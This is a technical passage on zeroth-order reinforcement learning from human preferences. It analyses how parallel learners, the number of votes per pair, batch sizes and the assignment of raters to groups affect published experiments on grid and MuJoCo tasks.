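Zhang and Ying used almost exactly this division in their experiment. The agent moves around a five-by-five grid for 20 steps, starting in the centre. Each square has a reward with probability 0.5, and the size of the reward is drawn from a standard normal distribution, so some rewards are negative. At each step the agent tries to move up, down, left or right, but with probability 0.4 it moves in the opposite direction. The policy has one parameter for each of the four moves on each of the 25 squares, 100 in total.

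A panel of 1,000 software raters voted according to the logistic link. With the panel undivided, ZPG and ZBCPG already outperformed the other methods, reaching average returns of 1.94 and 1.91 after 1,000 rounds. A reward model with a standard learning algorithm reached 1.80. Direct preference optimization reached −4.13, partly because its formula assumes that actions have predictable results. A version of it that kept collecting new trajectories reached 1.71.

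The parallel runs split the parameters into 1, 5 or 25 blocks, each with its own learner. Each learner collected 1,000 pairs per round, but all the learners shared the 1,000 raters. The last column shows the part of the bound that depends on votes, before multiplying by d².

| Learners | Parameters per learner | Raters and votes per pair | √(log M / M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.083 |
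| 5 | 20 | 200 | 0.163 |
| 25 | 4 | 40 | 0.304 |

With more blocks, the algorithm converged in fewer rounds but to a worse policy. How much worse is uncertain, because the paper shows this in a plot of the first 200 rounds and gives no table of final returns for the divided runs. The plot covers returns from −6 to 3, so early progress is much easier to see than a final difference of a few tenths.

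The faster progress is expected, because one learner tests a single direction among 100 parameters in each round, while 25 learners test 25 directions, each among four parameters. Even if the votes and trajectories are free of noise, the randomness of the direction makes the expected squared length of a single learner's update 100 times the squared length of the gradient. The factor is 20 with five learners and four with 25, provided each learner multiplies its slope by the number of parameters in its own block. The steadier estimate allows a larger learning rate.

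Fewer rounds would save human raters a lot of time. Each rater would need about seven hours to compare the 1,000 pairs in a round, so 200 rounds would take about 200 working days. The extra trajectories that the divided design needs take almost no effort to generate in a simulated grid, but they could be expensive to collect with physical robots.

### Testing the explanation

Zhang and Ying attribute the worse policies to the smaller groups, because fewer votes per pair increase the bias of the update. The bound seems to support this explanation, since its vote factor roughly doubles with five learners and more than triples with 25. Their theorem also requires on the order of H² votes, or 400, and groups of 200 and 40 fall short of that.

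This support is weaker than it looks, because the algorithm does not necessarily break below 400 votes. The exact condition in the proof is M ≥ 4(H/L)², where L limits how steep the inverse link can be and how sharply the policy's value can curve. With shares clipped at 0.001, as in the experiment, the steepness alone makes L at least 1,001, so a single vote meets the condition. However, a large L increases the vote term in the bound, which is multiplied by L².

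The vote factors in the table also describe a single learner with all 100 parameters. If vote errors shrink as 1/√M, 25 learners with 40 votes per pair each make vote errors about five times as large. But each learner multiplies its errors by 4/μ instead of 100/μ, a factor 25 times smaller. Combining the errors from 25 separate blocks multiplies their total length by √25, or five. These three effects cancel, so the worst-case vote error in the whole update is about the same with 25 learners as with one.

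The argument for bias is stronger under the Taylor approximation, in which the bias shrinks as 1/M. By the same calculation, the bias in the whole update could be up to 2.2 times as large with five learners and five times as large with 25. Whether that matters depends on the original size of the bias. The next table gives the average gap that the algorithm records for a pair, with logistic raters and shares clipped at 0.001.

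| True gap | 1,000 votes | 200 votes | 40 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 3.01 | 3.06 | 3.54 |
| 5 | 5.09 | 5.37 | 6.12 |

When the algorithm exaggerates some gaps more than others, it gives too much weight to the trajectories with those gaps, which changes the policy. Exaggerating every gap by the same percentage would only lengthen the steps. With 40 votes, the increase is 3% for a gap of 1 and 22% for a gap of 5, which could plausibly lead to a worse policy. With 200 votes, the largest increase in the table is 7%, and it would be surprising if that alone caused a large loss with five learners.

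Longer steps are another possible explanation. ZBCPG as published multiplies each slope by d, the number of parameters in the whole policy. If each of 25 learners multiplies by 100 instead of 4, and the designer adds up their estimates, the policy moves 25 times as far in each round. Averaging the estimates would undo this. The paper does not state whether the parallel runs added or averaged the estimates, or what learning rates they used. Longer steps would produce the pattern in the plot, with faster progress at first and larger random movements around a good policy later.

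The perturbations may also have differed in size. At the same μ, each parameter moves by 0.1μ in the undivided run, 0.22μ with five blocks and 0.5μ with 25. By the theorem's rule, a learner with 40 votes should use a μ about 1.6 times as large as a learner with 1,000 votes, other things being equal. If all the runs used the same μ, as the setup description suggests, it could not have been right for all of them.

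### Fewer votes without splitting

A second experiment reduced the number of raters but kept one learner. If fewer votes explain the results of the split, this learner should also have done worse. The table shows the average return after 1,000 rounds of 1,000 pairs each.

| Method | 1,000 votes per pair | 100 votes per pair |
|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 2.13 ± 0.09 | 2.02 ± 0.08 |
| ZBCPG | 1.90 ± 0.09 | 2.16 ± 0.09 |
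| Reward model | 1.72 ± 0.09 | 1.63 ± 0.09 |

ZPG got slightly worse, by about the margin of error. ZBCPG improved by 0.26, well outside the margin. There is no obvious reason fewer votes would improve learning, so the increase is probably due to luck in training. The margins would not reflect such luck, because they come from running the finished policies many times, not from repeating the training. If luck can change a result by 0.26, a similar difference between the curves in the splitting experiment would also be weak evidence.

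The size of the smaller panel is uncertain. The main text and the results table give 100 raters, but a caption on the training curves gives 200. With 200 raters, the groups were as large as those in the five-way split, and the experiment found no clear harm from their size. With 100, the groups were even smaller, so the result is at least as reassuring. In either case, the result provides little evidence about groups of 40.

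Random variation between trajectories may have hidden the effect of the number of votes. Suppose the gap between two paired trajectories typically varies by 3. Averaging over 1,000 pairs then leaves a typical error of 0.095 in the estimated difference between the policies. On pairs with a gap of 3, randomness in the votes contributes an error of about 0.005 with 1,000 votes per pair and 0.02 with 100. A tenfold cut in votes would therefore raise the combined error in each update by only about 2%.

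Returns fluctuated more with the smaller panel, and more with both zeroth-order algorithms than with the other methods. Zhang and Ying suggest that this is partly because their algorithms don't penalize large policy changes between rounds, and that adding such a penalty would probably help. A designer who stops training at an arbitrary round could get a noticeably worse policy from a small group, even if the average return over many rounds is the same.

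The two experiments also used different link functions for their raters, logistic in the splitting experiment and Weibull in the panel-size experiment. The Weibull link depends on the order of the two trajectories. Under it, a perturbed policy that is better by 3 gets 92% of the votes, but if it is worse by 3, the current policy gets 99.6%. Clipping shares at 0.001 then limits recorded gains to 9.4 and recorded losses to 3.3, so one gain of 6 and one loss of 6 would average about +1.3 instead of 0, even with a very large panel.

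A constant error of this kind adds noise to every update, but it does not push the policy in one direction over many rounds, because the algorithm is equally likely to perturb the policy in opposite directions. If large gaps were common, this noise could have made the difference between 1,000 and 100 votes hard to see. The panel-size experiment is therefore evidence that a single learner can work with fewer votes, but it does not rule out a larger effect of panel size with the logistic link.

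The perturbations also differed. In the panel-size runs, ZPG changed all 100 parameters and ZBCPG changed the 20 parameters for five randomly chosen squares. In the splitting runs, even the single learner used ZBCPG's random signs on all 100 parameters, and with more blocks, each learner changed only its own part of the policy. The number of learners also varied, and with it the total number of pairs. Any of these differences could explain why fewer votes were associated with a worse policy in one experiment but had no clear effect in the other.

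### Runs that would separate the causes

A more informative experiment would vary the number of learners and the votes per pair independently. Software raters are easy to add, so a researcher could give each of 25 learners its own 1,000.

| Learners | Votes per pair | Comparison with one learner and 1,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | Baseline |
| 1 | 40 | Changes only the votes |
| 25 | 1,000 | Changes only the number of learners |
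| 25 | 40 | Changes both, as in the published split |

All four runs should use the logistic link, random signs and 1,000 pairs per learner. If the single learner with 40 votes also ended with a worse policy, while 25 learners with 1,000 votes did not, the small groups would be the cause. If 25 learners did worse even with 1,000 votes, the cause would be how they update the policy. If only the run with 25 learners and 40 votes did worse, that would mean the two changes interact.

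The researcher should tune the learning rate and perturbation distance separately for each design, and repeat the training with different random seeds. A further run could replace the votes with the exact probability that a rater prefers each trajectory. This would remove the error in the votes but keep the randomness in the trajectories, showing the best result the algorithm could achieve with any number of raters.

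Lowering the learning rate late in training would also be a useful test. If the divided learners then caught up with the undivided one, their earlier shortfall would mostly have come from random movement caused by large steps, since a systematic bias would remain however small the steps became.

### How the result would change with people

The raters in these experiments are all simulated and independent, which probably exaggerates the harm that splitting would do with human raters. If raters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, groups of 1,000, 200 and 40 are equivalent to 9.9, 9.6 and 8.2 independent raters. Replacing M with these numbers gives vote factors of 0.48, 0.49 and 0.51 in the bound. Splitting the panel would therefore barely change the vote factor, but even the undivided panel of 1,000 would do worse than the simulated group of 40.

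A designer who wants fast progress and a good final policy could start with many groups and merge them as improvement slows. This would test many directions in the early rounds and collect more votes on each pair in the later ones. The published runs kept the same division throughout, so there is no evidence yet on whether merging works or when to do it. Zhang and Ying propose reusing votes from earlier rounds through momentum, which blends each new update with previous ones. That could reduce random noise without merging the groups, but it would keep any bias that the small groups share.

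The trade-off disappears when each learner has its own panel. Wang and colleagues, for example, use 100 simulated raters per learner.

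## Adding learners that each have a panel, and choosing the batch size

Wang and colleagues designed Par-S²ZPO (partitioned, sign-based stochastic zeroth-order policy optimization) for learners with separate panels. Its learners run on separate devices that may have little memory and slow connections. Each learner works on its own block of the policy's parameters and sends back one bit per round, which records whether its panel preferred the changed policy.

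### One round of Par-S²ZPO

Here d is the number of parameters in the policy, and a pair consists of two batches of trajectories, with D trajectories on each side. A round has five steps:

1. A central server picks +1 or −1 at random for every parameter and sends the list to all the learners.
2. Each learner moves the parameters in its own block by a distance μ, up or down according to the signs, and leaves the rest of the policy alone.
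3. The learner runs the current policy and the changed policy to produce D trajectories from each.
4. Its panel votes on which batch is better on average, and the majority decides. If the learner collects several pairs, it takes the majority of the panel's verdicts.
5. The learner reports +1 if the changed policy won and −1 if it lost. Every device then updates the whole policy, moving each block along its signs if the change won and against them if it lost.

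With 5,000 parameters and five learners, a round needs 5,005 bits of communication and no gradient calculation. Each learner stores only 1,000 parameters in addition to the current policy. Together, the five learners choose among 2⁵, or 32, possible updates, compared with two for a single learner, which could only move forward or backward along one direction.

The symbols in the paper differ from those used here.

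| Quantity | Symbol here | Symbol in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learners, each with its own group of raters | G | K |
| Votes per pair | M | P |
| Pairs per learner in a round | N | N |
| Trajectories on each side of a pair | D | D |
| Rounds | T | T |
| Total trajectories | 2 × D × N × G × T | M |

The panels judge each block's change separately, but the update changes all the blocks together, which can go wrong if the changes interact. For example, a longer stride and a faster one might each help a robot, but together they could make it fall. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues therefore had another panel compare the updated policy with the current one, and kept the update only if that panel preferred it. After three rejections in a row, the program halved both the learning rate and the perturbation distance.

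### Why more learners need fewer rounds

Suppose a policy has 100 parameters, and raising any of them by a small amount increases the reward by 0.1 times that amount. A single learner chooses at random which parameters to raise and which to lower, and compares that pattern with its opposite. Most of the 100 effects cancel out, so moving every parameter by 0.01 in the better direction gains about 0.008 on average. Four learners with 25 parameters each can choose the better direction for each block separately, so fewer effects cancel and the total gain is about 0.016.

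Four learners therefore gain twice as much per round as one learner with the same step. Doubling the step as well doubles the gain again and quadruples the loss from curvature, which grows with the square of the step. Both are then four times those of a single learner, so four learners can make as much progress in one round as one learner makes in four rounds.

The convergence bound of Wang and colleagues has the same form. Ignoring logarithms, the expected length of the gradient at a policy drawn from the run is at most

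constant × √d × [√(H / (T × G)) + √ε + √e]

H is again the number of steps in a trajectory, and ε is the limit on distinguishability for batches of size D. The voting error, e, depends on the number of pairs and the votes on each. T and G appear only as a product, so 15 learners with 10 rounds get the same bound as one learner with 150 rounds. Both designs use the same number of trajectories and, apart from the checks on each update, the same number of votes.

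This result requires the blocks to have gradients of roughly equal length. If only one of the four blocks in the example affected the reward, its learner would make all the progress and the other three would waste their raters' time. Wang and colleagues justify the assumption by supposing that the server draws new, large random blocks each round. But their algorithm as written fixes the blocks at the start, and they suggest assigning whole layers of a neural network to different learners. Layers can differ a lot in how strongly they affect behaviour, so the saving in rounds could be smaller.

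Adding learners also makes each comparison harder, even though the panels stay the same size, because each learner perturbs a smaller block and so changes the reward less. With equal gradients, the change shrinks in proportion to 1/√G, so with 15 learners it is about a quarter of its original size. Suppose a full perturbation changes the reward by 10 and 60% of raters would vote for the better policy. A panel of 100 would then pick the better policy 97% of the time. If the change shrinks to 2.6, only 52.6% of raters would vote for the better policy under the same linear link function, and the panel would be right about 66% of the time.

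The theory increases the perturbation distance in proportion to √G to compensate. A designer who adds learners should probably do the same, at least until the larger perturbations start to miss nearby improvements.

### The test with 1 to 15 learners

Wang and colleagues tested 1, 5, 10 and 15 learners on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: HalfCheetah, Hopper, a swimming robot and a two-legged walker. Each learner had 100 software raters with a linear link function and collected one pair per round. They reduced the number of rounds in proportion to the number of learners to keep the total number of trajectories fixed. The table gives the average return over 20 training runs.

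| Robot | 1 learner | 5 learners | 10 learners | 15 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,395 ± 28 | 4,399 ± 32 | 4,422 ± 25 | 4,425 ± 29 |
| Hopper | 2,625 ± 79 | 2,658 ± 76 | 2,595 ± 103 | 2,583 ± 85 |
| Swimmer | 91.4 ± 1.7 | 94.6 ± 2.0 | 92.6 ± 1.3 | 91.8 ± 1.4 |
| Walker2D | 2,434 ± 55 | 2,649 ± 42 | 2,553 ± 60 | 2,651 ± 51 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that performance stays the same once the spread is taken into account. This is fair for the first three robots, but the score on Walker2D rose by 215 points with five learners and by about as much with 15. They describe the margins as standard deviations. Even if the margins were standard errors, which would make the averages less certain, a gap of 215 would be about three times its uncertainty. The results therefore support the claim that adding learners doesn't reduce performance at a fixed number of trajectories, and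 on one robot it seems to have helped. The paper does not explain why.

The number of raters rises quickly as learners are added. On three of the robots, one learner trained for 150 rounds, so 15 learners trained for ten rounds each. The next table assumes that the checks on each update used extra trajectories, since the formula for the total does not include them.

| Learners | Rounds | Raters voting at once | Learners' pairs | Checks | Total votes |
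|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 100 | 150 | 150 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 30 | 500 | 150 | 30 | 18,000 |
| 10 | 15 | 1,000 | 150 | 15 | 16,500 |
| 15 | 10 | 1,500 | 150 | 10 | 16,000 |

The learners' panels are idle while the update is checked, so one of them could do the checking. Fifteen learners would then need 1,500 people to cast ten or eleven votes each, while a single learner would need 100 people to cast 300 votes each. At one round a week, the single learner's 150 rounds would take nearly three years, and the 15 learners' ten rounds would take ten weeks. A designer with only 100 raters would gain no speed, because the 15 learners would have to take turns using the same panel. Dividing those raters among the learners, as in the fixed-panel experiment, would end the waiting but leave each learner with six or seven votes per pair.

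It is hard to tell how much the robots learned from the votes, because Wang and colleagues first trained each policy by ordinary reinforcement learning and their table does not give the returns after this pretraining. Hopper had only 30 rounds with one learner, and so only two with 15. Two updates may have improved the policy as much as 30, or neither run may have moved far from the pretrained policy. Hopper got fewer rounds because its training converged faster, which suggests that it did improve.

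The learning rate makes the equal results more puzzling. Every run started with a rate of 0.01, although under the theory, shorter runs should use larger steps. With the same step size, 15 learners should gain about four times as much per round as one learner, but they have a fifteenth of the rounds. By this rough calculation, they would make about a quarter of the progress, unless curvature or rejected updates slowed the longer runs. Publishing the starting returns and the number of rejected updates would help explain the equal results.

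Wang and colleagues also tested a method in which each of the five learners perturbed the whole policy and the server averaged the directions their panels preferred. Par-S²ZPO did better than this method on all four robots and needed about 40% less storage on each device.

### How many raters each learner needs

The experiment used 100 raters in every panel, so it does not show whether 100 is a good number. Zhang and Ying's single-learner sign rule needs only one answer per pair. Their bound includes a voting error proportional to 1/N^(1/4), where N is the number of pairs, and to one over the square root of the link function's slope at zero. Taking the majority vote of a large panel of M raters increases that slope in proportion to √M, so the voting error becomes proportional to 1/(M × N)^(1/4). Doubling either the votes per pair or the number of pairs would reduce this error by 16%, but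 only additional pairs require more trajectories.

The bound does not show how little a large panel can add when trajectories vary by chance. Suppose the changed policy is better by 50 points on average, and each trajectory's return typically varies by 100 points. Raters have the linear link function from the experiment, where each point of difference adds one percentage point to the vote, up to 100%. The table shows how often the learner would move in the right direction with about 100 votes and one trajectory on each side.

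| Pairs (N) | Votes per pair (M) | Trajectories | Chance of the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 64% |
| 9 | 11 | 18 | 81% |
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 99.7% |

A single vote on a single pair would also be right about 64% of the time. The panel of 100 reliably identifies the better trajectory, but the worse policy produces the better trajectory in 36% of pairs. A large panel would be more useful if trajectories hardly varied. For example, if the better policy's trajectory were always 10 points better, a single rater would prefer it 60% of the time, while a majority of 100 raters would prefer it 97% of the time.

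Shared error further reduces the value of a large panel. If raters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, a panel of 100 is equivalent to 9.2 independent votes and a panel of 20 to 6.9. A designer with 1,500 raters might therefore do better with 75 learners and 20 raters each than with 15 learners and 100 raters each. No published experiment has tested this, and the larger number of learners would only help if each learner's smaller block still made a noticeable difference.

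Better evidence on panel size comes from a related algorithm in *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It trains several agents that act in the same environment, such as robots that have to avoid each other. Each agent has its own policy and its own raters, who see only what that agent and its neighbours do. All the agents perturb their policies at the same time, so one pair of joint trajectories serves every agent, and adding agents requires more raters but no extra trajectories.

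This arrangement makes it harder to tell which change helped. If one agent's raters see an improvement, a neighbour's perturbation may have caused it. Collecting more pairs in the same round does not resolve this, because every pair uses the same perturbations. The neighbours' effects average out only over many rounds.

Dai and colleagues estimate reward gaps by inverting the vote share, so each agent needs many votes per pair. Their main test had four agents on a five-by-five grid. Each agent collected 500 pairs per round with 1,000 votes on each, so the four used two million votes per round. They then varied the votes per pair from 200 to 1,000 and, separately, the pairs from 100 to 500. Both ranges are fivefold, so the comparison is fair. More votes per pair improved the results modestly, and more pairs improved them more clearly. More pairs also helped in a larger task with 20 agents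 chasing prey.

Dai and colleagues' convergence bound does not seem to predict this pattern, although they say it does. Under their settings, with a logistic link and the unknown constants set to 1, the part of the bound that depends on votes is at least three times as large as the part that depends on pairs, so the bound would favour adding votes. The simulation is more convincing than the bound here, because a worst-case limit on voting error can be very loose. However, the simulation used software raters and only five runs per setting.

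A single learner can also test several directions at once without dividing its parameters. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the learner perturbs the policy in a new random direction for every pair, so the average over many pairs approaches the true gradient. If all the pairs in a round shared one direction, adding pairs would only measure the slope along that direction more precisely.

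If the 100 pairs with one vote each in the last table used 100 different directions, a sign rule would make roughly seven times as much progress in the round, provided the designer tuned the step size for each design. Chen and colleagues use vote shares and replace the usual clipping with a straight-line extension of the inverse link function. This lets them prove that the bias falls as 1/M, faster than the older limit of 1/√M.

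### How many trajectories to show on each side

Showing raters a batch of trajectories from each policy reduces the effect of chance. If raters can judge the average of a batch, using four trajectories per policy halves the random variation. But each comparison then needs eight trajectories instead of two, so the same total number of trajectories allows only a quarter as many rounds.

Wang and colleagues chose the batch size, D, by plotting the average returns of batches of trajectories from a policy before and after a perturbation. For Hopper and Swimmer, the two policies were easy to tell apart with one trajectory per side, so they set D to 1. For HalfCheetah and Walker2D, the distributions overlapped heavily at D = 1 and much less at D = 4, so they chose 4. They did not report training results for other batch sizes.

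The next table shows the trade-off for one learner with 960 trajectories and one pair per round. As before, each trajectory's return typically varies by 100 points, and the panel always picks the batch with the higher average. If the better policy wins with probability p, the gain in a round is proportional to (2p − 1) times the step, and the loss from curvature is proportional to the step squared. With the best step size, total progress is therefore proportional to the number of rounds times (2p − 1)². In each case, the table scales progress so that its value at D = 1 is 100.

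| Trajectories per side (D) | Rounds | Better policy wins (gap of 50) | Progress (gap of 50) | Better policy wins (gap of 300) | Progress (gap of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 64% | 100 | 98% | 100 |
| 4 | 120 | 76% | 89 | almost always | 27 |
| 16 | 30 | 92% | 58 | almost always | 7 |

Larger batches waste trajectories when the policies are easy to tell apart, which supports the choice of D = 1 for Hopper and Swimmer. When the policies are hard to tell apart, D = 4 loses only 11% of the progress and needs a quarter of the votes. Raters would still watch the same number of trajectories, so a larger batch saves money only if each vote has a fixed cost, such as pay for the time a rater takes to decide.

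Larger batches help more when returns are lopsided, as with the robot that sometimes falls, because more rounds would not correct the error. Wang and colleagues' bound covers such cases. Zhang and Ying show that the limit on distinguishability shrinks at least as fast as 1/√D, up to a logarithm. If we put this rate into the bound, the best batch size grows as the total number of trajectories to the power 2/3, so with eight times as many trajectories, the best batch is four times as large. The formula cannot give the batch size itself because the constants are unknown.

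The plotting method is difficult to use outside a simulator. For D = 4, it took 500 batches, or 2,000 trajectories, from each policy, while a full training run with one learner used only 1,200. It also needed the true returns, which a designer who relies on votes does not have. In a pilot, the designer could instead show raters 50 pairs at each batch size, comparing one current policy with one perturbed policy, and count how often each wins. If one policy already wins 45 of the 50 pairs with single trajectories, larger batches are unnecessary. If the winner changes between batch sizes, returns may be lopsided, and the results from larger batches are more reliable.

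All of this assumes that people can judge the average of several trajectories. The closest evidence comes from *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Its interface arranges all the agent's behaviours in a tree that groups similar clips. Users pick two groups from the tree, edit them if they like, and say which is closer to what they want. Experts recorded 86.7% more preferences this way than by comparing single clips, and in simulations on six robotics tasks, the final policies' returns were 69% higher.

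These groups are easier to judge than Par-S²ZPO's batches, because a user can put all the falls in one group and all the successful walks in the other. A random batch from one policy might contain three good walks and a fall, and the rater could easily give that one vivid failure too much or too little weight. The interface also lets users choose what to compare, so the study doesn't show that grouping alone caused the improvement.

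Simulators offer another way to reduce chance differences. Chen and colleagues run both policies with the same random seed, so their trajectories are identical until the policies first choose different actions. For a language model, this means generating both answers from the same random numbers. Small perturbations then produce much less random variation, and single trajectories may be enough. This method does not work on a physical robot, because chance events in the real world cannot be replayed.

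### Fewer, larger rounds

The same question arises for methods that fit a reward model. Larger rounds save waiting time because many raters can vote in parallel, but the designer has to choose all the pairs in a round before seeing any of that round's votes. With smaller rounds, the designer can use each set of votes to choose the next pairs.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) analyses an algorithm that chooses when to pause and collect votes. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of features and keeps a running estimate of the weights. To produce a pair, it draws a random set of weights near the estimate, trains a policy for those weights, and runs both this policy and a reference policy. The estimate stays fixed until the next votes arrive, but the pairs still vary because each draw is different.

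The algorithm uses a matrix V to track how much information the collected pairs could provide. V starts as a multiple of the identity matrix, and each pair adds the outer product of x with itself, where x is the difference between the two trajectories' features. The determinant of V grows as the pairs cover more directions. When the determinant has grown by a chosen factor, 1 + C, the algorithm sends a batch of pairs to the raters and updates its estimate.

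If the learner collects n pairs in total and the reward has k features, the number of batches is at most

(k / ln(1 + C)) × ln(1 + n × s / k)

where s depends on the size of the features. With 10 features, s = 1 and C = 1, the formula allows about 100 batches for 10,000 pairs and 166 for a million. The batches get larger over time. When the pairs cover all 10 features evenly, each batch is about 7% of everything collected so far, which is seven pairs after the first 100 and about 700 after the first 10,000.

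Waiting longer raises the theoretical bound on regret, which is the reward lost by using imperfect policies during training, only in proportion to √(1 + C). Raising C from 1 to 3 would halve the number of batches and increase the bound by 41%. The result is less helpful for rewards with many features. With 1,000 features and 10,000 pairs, the formula gives an upper limit of nearly 3,500 batches, or about three pairs in each. Fewer may be needed, but the formula does not show that the six weekly deliveries typical of commercial projects are enough for a language model.

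Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also reduce the number of votes by choosing pairs through optimal experimental design. Their method repeatedly picks the pair that increases the determinant of V the most, which is the pair whose reward gap is most uncertain. Suppose 100 earlier pairs differed only in speed and one differed only in smoothness, all by one unit. If V started as the identity matrix, another pair that differs in speed would increase the determinant by 1%, while one that differs in smoothness would increase it by 50%, so the method would choose the smoothness pair. It stops once the chosen pairs provide as much information, by this measure, as one vote on every collected pair would.

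The method can choose the same pair more than once, so it also decides how many votes each pair gets. If only one collected pair differs in smoothness, several raters may judge it, while dozens of similar pairs that differ in speed get no votes. Repeated votes are reasonable here because no other pair in the batch would show how raters judge smoothness.

In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, this version performed best of the three that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested, with far fewer votes. All three did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The test used preferences generated by software on one simple task and did not measure waiting time. The savings also depend on the task, because in the worst case any algorithm with the same regret guarantee needs a number of votes proportional to the number of pairs.

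Choosing by the determinant alone favours pairs with very different features, even if every rater would give the same answer. To avoid this, *Active Reward Modeling* uses Fisher information, which favours varied pairs with moderate gaps in reward. It keeps the calculation fast by applying it only to the final layer of a neural reward model. The method outperformed other selection methods on several language models.

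### Votes that arrive late

A designer can eliminate waiting by letting the learner keep training while raters vote. The votes will then apply to an earlier version of the policy. How much this matters depends on whether the learner uses a reward model.

A vote used to train a reward model remains valid evidence of which of two behaviours a person prefers, as long as tastes have not changed. But the newer policy may behave in ways that none of the old pairs covered. For instance, a reward model trained on clips of a robot learning to stand may score its behaviour inaccurately once the robot starts to run. The designer should then take most new pairs from the latest policy, but can keep the old votes.

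For a zeroth-order method, an old vote can point in the wrong direction. The vote measures the slope of the reward at the policy's old position, and the convergence proofs assume that the slope changes by at most L for each unit of distance the policy moves. If the measured slope was 0.5 and L is 1, the slope is still at least 0.2 after the policy has moved 0.3, so the direction still leads uphill. After the policy has moved more than 0.5, the direction may lead downhill. A rule that uses only the sign of the slope tolerates delay better than one that uses its size, because the sign rule is unaffected until the slope changes sign.

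A designer who expects delays should therefore take smaller steps, which loses some of the time saved by not waiting. Par-S²ZPO's check on each update would also catch many outdated directions, but only if the votes used in the check are recent. A small panel available at short notice could do the checking while larger panels make the slower comparisons.

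## Assigning raters to groups

After choosing the number and size of the groups, the designer decides which raters go into each group and which pairs of behaviours each group judges. When groups judge different pairs, a difference between the groups can look like a difference between the behaviours, even if each pair gets many votes.

### How a split creates bias

Suppose a language model answers questions about cooking and tax, and each pair of answers has a short one and a long one. Group 1 judges the cooking pairs and chooses the short answer 73% of the time. Group 2 judges the tax pairs and chooses the short answer 50% of the time.

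One simple explanation is that the members of group 1 like short answers on any topic, while the members of group 2 don't care about length. Another is that the groups have the same tastes, and short answers suit cooking questions better than tax questions.

| | Votes for the short answer | If the groups differ | If the topics differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 on cooking | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Group 2 on tax | 50% | 50% | 50% |
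| Group 1 on tax | no votes | 73% | 50% |
| Group 2 on cooking | no votes | 50% | 73% |

The explanations disagree only about the cells with no votes, so a million more votes from the same design would not help. If the reward gap in favour of the short answer is a topic effect plus a group effect, the votes give one equation with two unknown differences:

(cooking effect − tax effect) + (group 1 effect − group 2 effect) = 1

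Suppose the groups really do differ and the model's users are evenly divided between the two tastes. About 62% of users would then choose the short answer on either topic, but a model trained on the raters' votes would learn to shorten its recipes and learn nothing about the length of its tax answers.

Differences in skill cause similar problems, because careless votes make the answers on a group's topic seem closer in quality than they are. Differences in instructions can also cause problems. If only group 2's instructions mention unsupported claims, the model may learn to avoid such claims in tax answers but keep making them in recipes.

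Parallel learners have the same problem when each has a fixed panel. A panel that likes short answers will push its learner's block of parameters toward short answers, whatever the other panels prefer.

### Four ways to assign raters

The simplest method is to shuffle the list of raters and split it into groups. Random groups still differ by chance, but the differences shrink as the groups grow. If raters' lasting tendencies again typically differ from the pool's average by 10 percentage points, the averages of two random groups will typically differ by 6.3 points with five raters in each, 3.2 points with 20, and 1 point with 200. Random assignment also spreads out traits that nobody measured.

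For small groups, the designer can improve on simple random assignment by balancing known traits. The designer sorts raters by a trait, such as their first language or their taste for short answers in the pilot, and then randomly divides each category evenly among the groups. If half of a large pool likes short answers, a random group of 20 will contain at least 14 people of one kind about 12% of the time, while a balanced group always has ten of each. Balanced groups also make it easy to compare the two kinds of rater, because both judge the same pairs.

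Some designers want each group to contain a single population, for example because only accountants can judge answers about tax. All the votes on a pair of answers then come from that population, so the designer learns more about how that population judges the pair. But if another population judges different pairs, the designer can't tell whether a difference in votes comes from the people or the pairs.

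The fourth option is to give all the groups some common pairs, which works with any of the other assignments.

| Assignment | What the designer can estimate | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | The preferences of the whole pool | How populations differ, unless the designer records who belongs to which |
| Groups balanced on known traits | The preferences of the pool, and how people with different recorded traits judge the same pairs | The effect of traits that nobody recorded |
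| One population per group, with separate pairs | Each population's preferences on its own pairs | Whether a difference comes from the population or the pairs |
| Groups with common pairs | How differently the groups judge the same answers | Errors that all the groups share |

### Linking the groups

The following diagram shows how common pairs, or raters who move between groups, connect the two topics:

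- Separate groups: cooking pairs — group 1 (no link) group 2 — tax pairs
- Common pairs: cooking pairs — group 1 — common pairs — group 2 — tax pairs
- Rotating raters: cooking pairs — raters who switch topics — tax pairs

A consistent difference in votes must come from the groups if both groups judge the same answers, and from the topics if the same people judge both topics and their standards have not changed in between. Either arrangement fills in the missing cells in the cooking and tax example.

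The common pairs should come from every topic. If group 1 likes short recipes but has no preference about tax answers, common pairs about tax alone would make the two groups look identical.

Assigning pairs to groups at random also keeps topics from correlating with groups, but measuring the difference between groups then takes more votes, because one group may happen to get pairs with better short answers. Suppose two groups of 20 raters each judge 50 pairs, the variance between pairs is 0.1, and the variance between votes on the same pair is 0.14. The typical error in the estimated difference between the groups is about 1.7 percentage points if they judge the same 50 pairs, and about 6.5 points if each group gets its own random 50. If every rater judges 500 pairs, the 50 shared pairs are a tenth of the work.

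These errors apply to comparisons between the particular people in the two groups. Comparing the populations they came from adds another error, because the result also depends on who happened to be chosen. With 20 raters per group and the 10-point tendencies above, this additional error is typically 3.2 points, however many pairs the groups share.

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) gives an exact condition for comparing individual raters. In its model, each rater adds a personal amount to the reward of any answer with a chosen attribute, such as being long. Two raters are linked if they have both judged at least one pair in which only one answer has the attribute. A pair of long answers does not count because it gives no evidence about a rater's taste for length.

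Links can form chains. If Ann shares such a pair with Ben, and Ben shares one with Carla, the designer can compare Ann with Carla. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the votes determine the difference in bias between any two raters in a chain. If no chain connects two sets of raters, as with the cooking and tax groups, the designer can compare raters within each set but not across them.

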